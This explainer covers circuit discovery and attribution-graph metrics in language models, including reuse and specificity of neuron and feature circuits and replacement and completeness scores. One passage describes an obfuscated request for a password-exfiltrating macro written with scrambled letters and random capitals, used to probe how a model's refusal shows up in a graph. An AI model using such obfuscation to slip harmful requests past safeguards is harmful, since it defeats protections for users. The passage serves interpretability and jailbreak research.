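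Neuron circuits showed the opposite pattern, with a median reuse of 3.9% and a mean specificity gap of 29.4 points. These figures come from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, and RelP gave a similar contrast.

### Feature circuits in Gemma 2

Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with dictionary features in the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They used one SAE with about 16,000 features for the residual stream after each of the 26 layers, taken from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs. They computed the error terms on the normal input and held them fixed during ablation. The error terms' share of the variance ranged from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22, so in some layers they restored a large part of the original activation after every ablation. This makes a low necessity score hard to interpret and a high one more convincing.

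| | Components | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of nodes in the task circuit | about 23 | 2,242 | 226 |
| Reuse | 91–100%, depending on the task | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Mean specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |

Feature circuits are about ten times smaller than neuron circuits, largely because of the selection rule, which takes the top 10% of scored units for each example. The model has 239,616 MLP neurons, so the rule selects about 24,000 of them. Features get a score only if their activation differs between the normal and the altered prompt, which is true of 10,700 to 31,100 features per example, so the rule selects 1,070 to 3,110. The circuits for individual examples therefore start out 8 to 22 times smaller for features than for neurons. The comparison is still informative, since ablating 226 features does about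 as much specific damage as ablating 2,242 neurons. However, each feature here describes the whole residual stream, including what attention has written, while a neuron belongs to one MLP.

Feature reuse was 41% for addition (4% with neurons), 29% for the color questions, 22% for names, and 2–5% for true-or-false expressions and science questions. Addition accounts for most of the difference between features and neurons in average reuse. When Li and Subramani required a feature to appear in three quarters of the example circuits instead of half, no task had reuse above 8.4%.

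Necessity was between 0.57 and 0.75 for addition, the color questions and both sets of science questions, so the circuits matter for these tasks even with the errors held fixed. It was near zero for the other two tasks, but this means little for true-or-false expressions because the model gets only 51% of them right to begin with.

The specificity gap is similarly split between tasks. It averages 28.3%, but two tasks have no gap, so the other four must average about 42%. Of these four, addition loses all of its accuracy when its own circuit is ablated, and the other three lose 55–72% of theirs. All four also lose 26–31% of their accuracy when another task's circuit is ablated, which is a large drop for a supposedly unrelated circuit. For the science questions, some of this drop probably comes from ablating the circuit for the other science set, since the two sets are so similar.

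Features are therefore no better than neurons at isolating one task in this model. Mueller and colleagues also found that SAE features did no better than an activation vector's plain coordinates in another part of their benchmark, which tests whether a method can find a given concept inside the vector. Feature splitting does not seem to explain the low reuse, since SAEs with four times as many features gave the same reuse for names and color questions and only slightly less for addition.

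### The shared features of the name task

The name task shows most clearly what a task circuit can leave out. Its circuit has 256 features that appear in at least half of the example circuits, and ablating all of them leaves the accuracy at 1.00. But when Li and Subramani ablated each example's own top 10% of features, the log probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats. A drop of 12 nats would reduce a probability of 90% to about 6 in a million.

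They conclude that the shared features encode the prompt template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. As an invented example, suppose each of 100 names has its own feature and is the right answer in 10 of the 1,000 prompts. Each name's feature is then decisive in 1% of the prompts, far short of the 50% needed for the task circuit. A feature for the sentence pattern can matter a little in every prompt and so be included in the circuit.

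Averaging the scores, as Marks and colleagues do, has the same result. A feature with an effect of 5 in 1% of the prompts averages 0.05, while a feature with an effect of 0.2 in all of them averages 0.2. A threshold of 0.1 keeps the second and drops the first, even though only the first determines the answer. A circuit averaged over a task describes what the examples have in common, which doesn't determine the answer in the name task.

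Subject-verb agreement largely avoids the problem because the answer always depends on the subject's number, so the features that determine it are important in almost every pair. The good scores of small agreement circuits may therefore be partly due to the task having only two possible answers. Tasks that involve names, facts or places are more like the name task.

The fixed error terms cannot explain why accuracy stayed at 1.00. If they were enough to preserve the right name, ablating each example's own features would not have reduced that name's probability so much.

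The comparison has two weaknesses. An example's own top 10% contains at least 1,070 features, more than four times as many as the shared set, and Li and Subramani report no control of equal size for it, so some of the 12 to 20 nats may be general damage. Accuracy is also less sensitive than log probability, since the shared features could lower the probability of the right name from 90% to 50% without changing the accuracy. Their claim that the shared features encode the template is a guess. These features must respond to the names at least slightly, because a feature gets a score only if its activation changes when the two names in the prompt swap places.

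### Two ablations and two ways of choosing nodes

Li and Subramani repeated the component and neuron experiments with mean ablation and got similar results, although the findings of Miller and colleagues suggest that the ablation method might change them. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy lost under zero ablation and under mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for components. For neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with integrated gradients and 0.80 with RelP. The mean necessity of neuron circuits was 0.49 under both ablations with integrated gradients, and their mean specificity gap was 29.4 points under zero ablation and 36.1 under mean ablation.

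Average scores under zero and mean ablation agree better than individual results do. In Llama 3.2 3B, the specificity gap of neuron circuits was 19.9 points under zero ablation and 32.2 under mean ablation. With RelP, the necessity of neuron circuits in the instruction-trained version of the same model was 0.49 under zero ablation and 0.36 under mean ablation. Li and Subramani tested SAE features only with zero ablation, though zero is a normal value for a feature, since features are inactive on most inputs.

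The removal test is probably more robust than the faithfulness test because it replaces fewer nodes. A faithfulness test sets almost the entire model to replacement values, so spoofing can occur in many places. The removal test ablates 2,242 of 239,616 neurons, or about 1%. Comparing the result with a control set also accounts for some of the damage that any ablation would do.

The choice of attribution method has a much larger effect on which nodes are in the circuit. Li and Subramani compared the circuits from integrated gradients and RelP using the Jaccard index, which is the number of nodes in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. If both circuits have 100 nodes, an index of 0.23 means that they share about 37, and 0.16 means about 28. Changing the method changed the component circuit more than changing the task did,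 since the component circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

The circuits behaved alike even though they had few nodes in common. In Gemma 2, the two methods' results correlated at 0.92 for reuse, 0.73 for necessity and 0.87 for the specificity gap. Claims about what kind of circuit a task has are therefore more reliable than claims that a particular node belongs to it.

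Some of the disagreement between RelP and integrated gradients could come from redundancy. Li and Subramani calculate RelP's slopes on the altered prompt, as if restoring one node at a time, while integrated gradients averages slopes at five points along the path between the two prompts. Chen and colleagues showed that restoring nodes finds interchangeable ones and removing nodes finds jointly required ones, so RelP and integrated gradients may be finding different parts of the same mechanism. Running both with slopes from the same prompt would show how much of the disagreement remains.

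## How influence is divided between features and error nodes in attribution graphs

A circuit averaged over many examples can miss details specific to one of them, as happened with the features for particular names in the name task. An attribution graph avoids this because it describes a single prompt. Two scores summarize how much of the graph consists of errors. Both are computed from the strengths of the graph's edges, without ablation.

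### Building the graph

Ameisen and colleagues first run the original model on the prompt. They feed each MLP's input to the transcoders to see which features are active, and store the error vector for each layer and token position. With a CLT, the reconstruction at layer 10 is the sum of what the features in layers 1 to 10 write there, so the error is the part of the layer 10 MLP output that these features together miss.

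They then build a local replacement model, in which the features and the stored errors take the place of the MLPs. On this prompt it has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original model, because it includes the errors. The stored errors would be wrong for another prompt. The researchers compare this to approximating a curve near one point, which is exact at that point and gets worse farther away.

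Two other parts of the model make it hard to say how much one feature contributes to another. Attention patterns determine how strongly each token attends to the tokens before it, and normalization divides a vector by a measure of its size. Both change whenever the activations change, so Ameisen and colleagues freeze them at the values they have on the prompt being studied. Between one feature and the next, the model then only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds. The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold below which a feature stays at zero.

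The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

edge(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) adds up all the linear routes from what s writes to what t reads. Suppose a feature at the subject has an activation of 3, and an attention head carries 0.4 of what it writes to the position before the verb. If the dot product with the vector that the later feature reads is 1.5, and normalization divides by 2, the edge is 3 × 0.4 × 1.5 / 2 = 0.9. A CLT feature writes to several layers, so its edge includes everything it writes before the target's layer.

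A feature's pre-activation, which is its input before the threshold, is then the sum of its incoming edges:

h_t = Σ a_s · w(s→t), summed over all sources s

The formula Ameisen and colleagues give for this sum leaves out a_s, although their definition of an edge includes it. Transcoders with a bias also add a constant that has no node in the graph.

The graph has four types of nodes: input tokens, features, errors and the logits of possible next tokens. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) applies the same algorithm to Qwen3 models, using per-layer transcoders. Its graphs include the most probable next tokens until these cover 95% of the probability or there are ten of them. An edge into a logit measures how much the source raises that token's score compared with the average token.

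Finding all the edges into one node takes one backward pass. About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Hanna and Ameisen limit the work by tracing back from only the 7,500 most influential features. Computing a graph then takes seconds for their smallest model and a minute or two for their 14-billion-parameter model.

The graph can't explain the attention patterns, because they are frozen. One prompt from Ameisen and colleagues mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and later ends with the word "Aunt". Models typically complete such a prompt with an attention head that attends to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The scores do not count this gap as error, because the edges start at an input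 token.

### Why tracing stops at an error node

In the original model, the error at an MLP depends on earlier features because they affect the MLP's input. This dependence is nonlinear and runs through the MLP's neurons, which the graph has replaced. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the error as a constant, so its node has only outgoing edges.

A feature that affects the output only through an error node has no influence in the graph. Suppose a plural feature in layer 3 drives the MLP in layer 8, and the layer 8 transcoder has no feature for what this MLP adds. The graph then shows a layer 8 error node promoting "are", with no edge from the layer 3 feature to that node.

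An attribution graph has one error node for each layer and token position, so a ten-token prompt in a 26-layer model gives 260 of them. Each can have an edge to any later feature or logit. Errors therefore enter the graph at every layer, while all other information enters through the tokens at the bottom.

### From edges to influence

An edge shows only a direct effect, but most nodes also affect the output through other nodes. Ameisen and colleagues add up all of these paths as follows:

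1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Put the results in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source.
4. Compute B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
5. Average the rows of B that belong to the logits, weighting each by the probability of its token.

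Consider an invented graph with one input token, one feature f, one logit and two error nodes. All of its edges are positive.

| Target | Edge from the token or f | Edge from an error | Sum | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1.8 from the token | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Logit | 2.8 from f | 1.2 | 4.0 | 0.7 and 0.3 |

The matrix A contains the shares. The strength of a path is the product of its shares, and A² contains the strengths of all two-step paths. The path from the token through f to the logit has a strength of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. No path in this graph is longer than two steps, so A³ and all later terms are zero. The series also ends in a real graph, because edges only run forward and a path can't loop. The inverse gives the same sum without computing each term.

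| Node | Influence on the logit |
|---|---|
| f | 0.70 |
| Token | 0.42 |
| Error feeding the logit | 0.30 |
| Error feeding f | 0.28 |

These influences overlap. The 0.70 for f is the sum of the 0.42 from the token and the 0.28 from the error that feeds f, so only the influences of the tokens and errors add up to 1. A node's influence is the probability that a random walk backward from the logit reaches it. At each step, the walk follows an incoming edge with probability equal to that edge's share, and it ends at a token or an error, since neither has inputs.

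When a graph has several logits, a node's overall influence is the average of its influence on each logit, weighted by the logits' probabilities. If the model gives "are" 60% and "were" 30%, and a node has an influence of 0.5 on "are" and 0.2 on "were", its overall influence is (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2) / 0.9 = 0.4.

As printed, the pseudocode from Ameisen and colleagues gives every node an influence of 0, because it multiplies B by the logit weights and no edges leave a logit. Transposing B before the multiplication fixes this.

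### The two scores

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the input tokens instead of the error nodes. In the example it is 0.42, the probability that the backward walk ends at the token.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe the replacement score as the fraction of influence from input tokens to output logits that flows through features. None of the tokens' influence can flow through error nodes, though this wording may suggest otherwise. Error nodes have no inputs, so they are starting points for influence, as tokens are. Ameisen and colleagues confirm this, noting that the tokens' total influence in an unpruned graph is exactly the replacement score. The score also includes paths that go from a token to the logit through attention alone, without passing through any feature.

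The graph completeness score looks at each node separately. For each node, it takes the share of the input that does not come from errors, and then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence. A logit's weight is its probability, here set to 1. In the example, the logit has a non-error share of 0.7 and a weight of 1, and f has a non-error share of 0.6 and a weight of 0.7:

(1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.7) = 1.12 / 1.7 ≈ 0.66

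Ameisen and colleagues say that the completeness score gives more "partial credit", whereas the replacement score favors complete explanations. The difference is clearest in a long chain. Suppose a chain runs from a token through five features to the logit, and each feature and the logit get 10% of their input from an error node. Each of these nodes is 90% explained, so the completeness score is 0.9. The replacement score counts only the influence that reaches the logit from the token through all six steps, so it is 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

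The two scores differ only through the length of the paths. If R is the replacement score, C the completeness score and S the average number of steps in the backward walk, then

C = 1 − (1 − R) / S

This is because 1 − R is the probability of ending at an error, and S is the total weight of the nodes that have inputs. In the small graph, the walk ends after one step with probability 0.3 and after two steps with probability 0.7, so S = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7 and C = 1 − 0.58 / 1.7 ≈ 0.66, as before. (1 − R) / S is the error per step. Completeness therefore measures how well the features explain a typical step, while the replacement score measures how much of the explanation can be traced all the way back to the input.

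Completeness can never be lower than the replacement score, because a walk has at least one step. If the paths are long, completeness can also be high for a graph that explains little from beginning to end. Per-layer transcoders produce longer paths than CLTs, so they get a lower replacement score at the same error per step. The replacement score is therefore the better first measure of how much of a behavior the features leave unexplained. Completeness is more useful for judging whether one part of the graph, such as the inputs to one important feature, is reliable enough to interpret.

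### The public implementation

Anthropic (2025) released circuit-tracer, an open-source library for computing attribution graphs, in May 2025. It supports both CLTs and per-layer transcoders. According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, it covers open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families with up to 27 billion parameters. By default it uses the same limits as Hanna and Ameisen, with at most 7,500 features and ten logits. The file graph.py contains the code for computing influence and pruning the least influential nodes.

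Implementations of the completeness score can differ in how they treat nodes without inputs. Tokens and errors have influence, but there is nothing to take a share of. Leaving them out of the average gives the 0.66 above. A program might instead calculate each node's non-error share as 1 minus its error share, which equals 1 for a node with no inputs at all. If such nodes stay in the average, their weights of 0.42, 0.30 and 0.28 add 1 to both the top and the bottom of the fraction:

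(1.12 + 1) / (1.7 + 1) ≈ 0.79

The same graph then looks considerably more complete, partly because its error nodes count as fully explained. Birardi and Paulo's definition refers to the incoming edges of "all nodes", which fits either calculation.

The scores that Ameisen and colleagues report fit the version without the extra nodes better. Their CLT graph with a completeness of 0.80 has a replacement score of 0.61. That version gives an average walk of 0.39 / 0.20 ≈ 1.95 steps, which is plausible. Including the extra nodes gives 0.95 steps, but a walk has at least one. Rounding could bring the figure up to about 1, but then almost no influence in the graph would pass through features. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show how other programs calculate completeness, so completeness scores are only safe to compare if the same code produced them. Replacement scores don't have this problem.

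### What unsigned weights hide

Taking absolute values removes the distinction between promoting and suppressing. Suppose a logit gets +5 from one feature, −5 from another and +1 from an error node, and both features get all their input from tokens. The two features cancel, so the logit's net input of +1 comes entirely from the error. But the absolute values are 5, 5 and 1, so the features get 10/11 of the influence on the logit. The replacement score is 0.91 and the completeness score is 0.95.

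Keeping the signs would give the three inputs shares of 500%, −500% and 100%, because the net input is 1. These signed shares become very large whenever the inputs nearly cancel, much as faithfulness does when the model barely outperforms the empty circuit. Ameisen and colleagues mention another option, setting negative edges to 0, which keeps all shares between 0 and 1 but leaves suppression out of the graph.

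Setting negative edges to 0 can change the scores considerably. Suppose the error feeding f in the small graph has an edge of −1.2 instead of 1.2. With absolute values, all the shares stay the same and the replacement score is still 0.42. If negative edges are set to 0, all of f's input comes from the token, and the replacement score rises to 0.70.

Cancellation can also make the scores understate how much is happening in the errors, because an error node is one vector with a single edge to each target. Suppose a feature gets 3 from other features, and its error input consists of two concepts missing from the dictionary, one contributing +2 and the other −1.5. These sum to an edge of 0.5, so the error share is 0.5 / 3.5 ≈ 14%. If the two concepts had separate edges, as features do, their absolute values would add up to 3.5 and the error share would be 3.5 / 6.5 ≈ 54%.

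### Why neither score is a causal test

Researchers measure faithfulness and complement faithfulness by intervening on the model. The graph scores measure how influence is divided between features and error nodes in a single unchanged run, so they don't predict what the model would do without the error nodes.

The answer to that question can vary widely for the small graph. The table compares three versions of the graph that differ only in the sign of the edge from the error to f and in the threshold of f. In the last version, f has an activation of only 0.6, but its weight on the logit is five times larger, so its edge to the logit is still 2.8. The last column gives the logit's input after removing both errors, as a percentage of the original 4.0.

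| Edge from error to f | Threshold of f | Replacement score | Completeness | Input left without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.2 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 42% |
| +1.2 | 2.0 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0% |
| −1.2 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 210% |

In the first version, the replacement score equals the share of the logit that remains without the error, as it always does when all edges are positive and no feature crosses its threshold. In the second, the token's 1.8 is below f's threshold without the error, so f switches off and the logit loses all its input. In the third, the error was suppressing f, and removing it triples f's activation.

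These calculations assume that the rest of the model stays the same. In the original model, removing the errors could change the attention patterns or activate features that were inactive on the prompt and so are missing from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues therefore run separate interventions on the original model to check what their graphs suggest.

The scores also subtract no baseline, whereas faithfulness subtracts the empty circuit's performance to isolate what distinguishes one sentence from another. An attribution graph explains the whole logit. For "The teachers", a feature that makes the model expect some verb raises "is" as well as "are", and its influence on "are" counts as much as a plural feature's. A graph could therefore have a high replacement score because its features explain why the model expects a verb, while most of the information about whether that verb is singular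 or plural comes from error nodes.

Hanna and Ameisen studied sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to output "an" because it is about to output "accountant". They measured the share of influence between tokens and logits that passes through features for the planned word. The share was not large in any of the models, although ablating these features made the models worse at choosing "an". They think much of the influence goes through features that promote both "a" and "an".

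One way to reduce this problem is to use the circuit-tracer library's option to trace back from a chosen direction, such as the difference between the logits of "are" and "is", instead of from a single token's logit. Influence that raises both logits equally then cancels out. The replacement score of such a graph would be closer to what the agreement experiments measure, though it would still describe only one prompt and ignore the signs of the edges.

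## How large the error share is in measured graphs

The error share of a graph depends on the model, the transcoders and the prompt. The most detailed measurements come from an 18-layer research model that Ameisen and colleagues used to develop the method. Other groups have since published higher scores for a few small open models, but those scores are hard to compare with the original ones.

### The 18-layer model

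Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million features for this model, and per-layer transcoders for comparison. They report these scores for the 10-million-feature version of each.

| Transcoders | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |

Error nodes therefore account for 39% of the influence on the output with the CLT and 63% with the per-layer transcoders.

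These are probably scores for a single prompt, not averages. Ameisen and colleagues averaged the scores of unpruned graphs over 260 prompts, but they present those results in a chart. The table comes after the chart and introduces some example graphs. Each row links to a graph for "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". This sentence seems to be standard wording from the US patent office. The prompt is on a separate list that the researchers chose to exercise basic abilities such as arithmetic, factual recall and memorization, so it may not be typical of the text the model usually sees.

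The 260 prompts are short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding its books. Ameisen and colleagues chose places where the model predicts the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out trivial predictions. One prompt, about types of projectors, ends with "depending on how images are", and the next word is "projected".

Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the average scores on these prompts the most. Adding features also helped a lot, with diminishing returns. Returns should diminish if transcoder errors resemble the SAE errors that Engels and colleagues studied, because larger SAEs mainly reduced the linear part of the error and left much of the rest.

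A graph's error share can be larger than the CLT's reconstruction error. The largest CLT has a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token, but in the telephone graph about 20% of the input to a typical node comes from errors. This may be partly because reconstruction error is normally a share of a vector's squared length, while an edge depends on the length itself. An error with 11.5% of the squared length is about a third as long as the whole vector, since √0.115 ≈ 0.34.

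Ameisen and colleagues also ran the model with the CLT in place of every MLP and without error terms. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the prompts. This test is harsher than the replacement score because an error in one layer changes the input to all later layers, where the CLT may do worse on activations it wasn't trained on.

### Why longer paths lose more

The CLT and the per-layer transcoders have nearly the same completeness score, but their replacement scores differ by 0.24, mostly because of path length.

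Ameisen and colleagues calculate average path length from the same matrix of normalized edges they use to calculate influence. They weight each path length by the share of the tokens' influence on the output that arrives through paths of that length. If the tokens had an influence of 0.1 through one-step paths, 0.2 through two-step paths and 0.2 through three-step paths, the average length would be (0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 3) / 0.5 = 2.2 steps. For the capital-city prompt, the average was 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders.

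The losses to error nodes compound along a path. As a rough check, which does not appear in the paper by Ameisen and colleagues, one can treat the completeness score as the share that survives each step:

0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40

The calculated values are close to the reported replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37, but the match is partly luck, because the path lengths come from the capital-city prompt and the scores from the telephone prompt. The calculation also does not account for differences in path length within a graph.

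The formula C = 1 − (1 − R) / S links the two scores to S, the average length of the backward walk, and allows a better check using only the telephone graphs. The walk averages about 1.95 steps in the CLT graph, as calculated earlier, and (1 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 2.86 steps in the per-layer graph.

These walks are shorter than the paths above partly because some end early at an error node. If the per-layer graph had the CLT's error of 20% per step instead of 22%, its replacement score would be about 1 − 0.20 × 2.86 ≈ 0.43. The extra steps therefore account for about 0.18 of the 0.24 difference, and the larger error per step accounts for the rest.

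Per-layer transcoders need more steps partly because the residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues observed this in their 18-layer model, and other researchers had found it in several families of open models. Because of normalization, this growth weakens the effect of what early layers wrote, so the model has to write the same information again, more strongly, in later layers to keep it usable. One CLT feature can represent all this rewriting, but per-layer transcoders need a new feature for each layer that does it, and each new feature gets some of its input from an error node.

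The CLT also has an advantage in this comparison because it has more parameters. A CLT feature has one vector for reading and a separate vector for each layer it writes to, an average of nine in this model, while a per-layer feature has one of each. So at 10 million features, the CLT is about five times as large. Ameisen and colleagues report that CLTs also did better on some metrics, and about equally well on others, when both kinds took the same amount of compute to train.

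### A refusal that starts in error nodes

In some graphs, error nodes hide nearly everything that matters. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a disguised request for malware. The prompt asks for an office macro that finds and exfiltrates passwords, but its text has scrambled letters and random capitals, as in "pASWORdS". The model refuses. Its graph contains refusal features at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the garbled words are error nodes, so a researcher can't trace the refusal back to its cause. The graph doesn't show whether the model worked out what the words meant or refused because the text looked like an attempt to get around its rules.

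Ameisen and colleagues do not find this surprising, since the prompt is very unlike ordinary text and the CLT probably predicts the MLP outputs badly on it. But people who study jailbreaks are interested in this kind of prompt, so average scores on ordinary text are likely too optimistic for their purposes.

A graph can fail in this way and still have a reasonable completeness score. Suppose a chain runs from a garbled token through an early feature and a refusal feature to the output. The output and the refusal feature each get 90% of their input from the node before them, but the early feature gets only 10% of its input from the token and the rest from an error node. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08. The completeness score is

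(1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.1) / (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) ≈ 0.66

A chain of the same length that lost 34% at every step would have the same completeness score but a replacement score of about 0.29. The replacement score is therefore a better warning of a broken link near the input, but finding the link still requires looking at individual nodes.

Error nodes also cause trouble on more ordinary prompts. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, an August 2025 survey by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, reports that error nodes are in many cases too prevalent for them to trace the important circuits. The survey does not say how many cases, but some of the researchers developed the method, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problem.

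### Scores for open models

Lindsey and colleagues trained many kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, each on 100 million tokens, and compared their replacement scores on 260 curated prompts, possibly the same 260 used to evaluate the 18-layer model. The per-layer transcoders had four times as many features per layer as the CLTs, which made the numbers of parameters roughly equal. CLTs still got higher replacement scores, but per-layer transcoders were "not dramatically worse". The large gap in the telephone graph may therefore be partly due to the CLT's extra parameters, although GPT-2 small also has only 12 layers, which limits path length.

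Their results for GPT-2 small also show that better reconstruction does not always raise the replacement score. Skip transcoders are per-layer transcoders with an added linear connection from the MLP's input to its output. They reconstruct the MLP's output better than ordinary per-layer transcoders, but their replacement scores were generally no higher. Lindsey and colleagues think the linear connection passes along errors from earlier layers. If it contributes 1.0 to a later feature, and 0.3 of this comes from errors in earlier layers, the whole 1.0 counts toward reconstruction but only 0.7 counts toward the replacement score. In Llama 3.2 1B, the better reconstruction outweighed this disadvantage, though CLTs still did better.

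In another experiment, fine-tuning a set of skip transcoders made the model's predictions without error terms more like the original model's. The KL divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, and the share of unexplained variance hardly changed. But the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. The transcoders may have learned to correct one another's errors, which would help when the error terms are missing but not in an attribution graph, which includes them.

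*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that trains CLTs and uses circuit-tracer to compute the graphs. It reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The Llama CLT has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, about a million in total, and took 17 hours to train on eight GPUs. The paper also shows a GPT-2 graph for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', with a replacement score of 0.77.

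These scores are much higher than the telephone graph's, but they are weaker evidence than their size suggests. They are approximate, and the same figures are given for two models of different sizes. Draye and colleagues say that their library reproduces the behavior of closed-source CLTs, yet Ameisen and colleagues report 0.61 for a CLT with about ten times as many features. Both results could be right, but then something other than the number of features must explain the difference.

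Draye and colleagues tried training for the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy, so they still minimize reconstruction error instead. Experiments by Lindsey and colleagues suggest that reconstruction error is a good substitute within one type of transcoder, where the two measures are highly correlated, but works less well for choosing between types.

Other work on open models reports how well the transcoders imitate the model, which is less informative about the graphs. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a CLT for GPT-2 small with 589,824 features, of which 79 are active on an average token. Its token accuracy is 59%. If this is the share of tokens on which the model's top prediction stays the same without error terms, the comparable figure for the 18-layer model is 50%. But Ameisen and colleagues excluded the model's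 most confident predictions from that 50% figure, and those are probably the easiest to match.

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended attribution graphs to images in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. They trained per-layer transcoders for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, allowed 48 active features per token, and judged the transcoders by the share of variance they left unexplained. Their graphs keep the errors as separate nodes. The model turns an image into 256 tokens and has 34 layers by their count, so one image alone can add as many as 8,704 error nodes. The share of unexplained variance does not show how much of the influence on the output comes from these nodes.

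### Why the scores are hard to compare

Within one type of transcoder, a smaller reconstruction error usually goes with a higher replacement score, but the published figures show the opposite pattern across different models.

| Source and model | Transcoders | Layers | Reconstruction error | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, research model | Cross-layer | 18 | 11.5% | 0.61 |
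| Lindsey and colleagues, GPT-2 small | Per-layer with skip connection | 12 | 22.6% | 0.72 |
| Draye and colleagues, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | Cross-layer | 12 and 16 | 20–30% | about 0.8 |

The transcoders with the smallest error have the lowest score, but the rows also differ in other ways, so this does not show that worse reconstruction improves the score.

One difference between the scores is the prompts. The score of 0.61 probably comes from one sentence, while the GPT-2 score of 0.72 is presumably an average over 260 prompts. A short, common pattern such as naming the opposite of a word is likely to use features that the dictionary has learned well, but the dictionary can do badly on strange text, as it did on the malware prompt. An average over random passages will lie somewhere between the two, so the choice of prompts could easily change a score by a tenth or more.

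Allowing more active features per token also makes the errors smaller and the replacement score higher, but it makes the graph harder to read. Lindsey and colleagues therefore plot replacement scores against the number of active features instead of giving one score for each design. Draye and colleagues report their scores "at low sparsity levels", which could mean few active features or many. In their Llama run, the number of active features per token fell below 100 a third of the way through training and kept falling, so the first meaning seems more likely. If so, sparsity does not explain why their scores are higher than those for the 18-layer model, where 88 features are active.

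A model with more layers has more places where errors can enter, and its paths may be longer because more layers may rewrite the same information. Larger models can also be harder to reconstruct. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, Ameisen and colleagues trained a CLT with 30 million features. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%, with 235 active features per token. This was worse than the CLT for the 18-layer model, which had a third as many features and used fewer of them at once. Scores for GPT-2 are therefore a poor guide to how much a graph for a large model would leave unexplained.

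Finally, groups calculate the scores differently. In GPT-2 small, the first token of a text has an unusually large vector. Lindsey and colleagues found that this distorted their results, so they put an end-of-text marker before every prompt and excluded it from the attribution. A GPT-2 score calculated without this correction may not be comparable with theirs.

The completeness score is especially sensitive to the program, because some programs may count tokens and error nodes as fully explained. If the telephone graph's score of 0.80 leaves these nodes out, as the figures suggest, adding them would change it to

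(1.95 × 0.80 + 1) / (1.95 + 1) ≈ 0.87

That would account for almost half of the difference between 0.80 and the 0.95 of Draye and colleagues. Their scores also imply an average backward walk of (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.95) = 4 steps, or 3 if their program counts the extra nodes. Either is surprisingly long for a CLT, although rounding could change the figure by a step or more. A comparison of two dictionaries should use the same program and prompts for both sets of graphs, and a similar number of active features.

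Newer kinds of graphs will make comparisons even harder. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention (OpenMOSS)* describes graphs for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that contain features for attention as well as for the MLPs. These graphs can show why the model attends to a given token, which ordinary attribution graphs leave out. But influence that passes through attention in a single step in an ordinary graph goes through additional features in these, and those features presumably have errors of their own. Such a graph could therefore have a lower replacement score than an ordinary one and still explain more of what the model does.

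## Influence carried by features nobody has labeled

A graph can have few error nodes and still explain little, because a feature explains something only after someone has worked out what it responds to and what it does. Birardi and Paulo report that a graph for a short factual prompt in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 routinely has 600 to 5,000 features, and cite an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read one graph. Researchers therefore label only a few features. Some of the influence on the output passes only through labeled features, some passes through unlabeled features, and some starts in error nodes. The scores for unpruned graphs separate out the influence from error nodes but combine the other two kinds.

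### Circuits small enough to read

Marks and colleagues hand-labeled an 86-node circuit for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", but its faithfulness is only 0.21. They kept the circuit this small by including only nodes with an estimated indirect effect above 0.1 in absolute value. In the earlier worked example, where the full model scores 3.2 and the empty circuit 0.2, a circuit with this faithfulness would score 0.83. It would favor the correct verb by about 2.3 to 1, compared with 25 to 1 for the full model.

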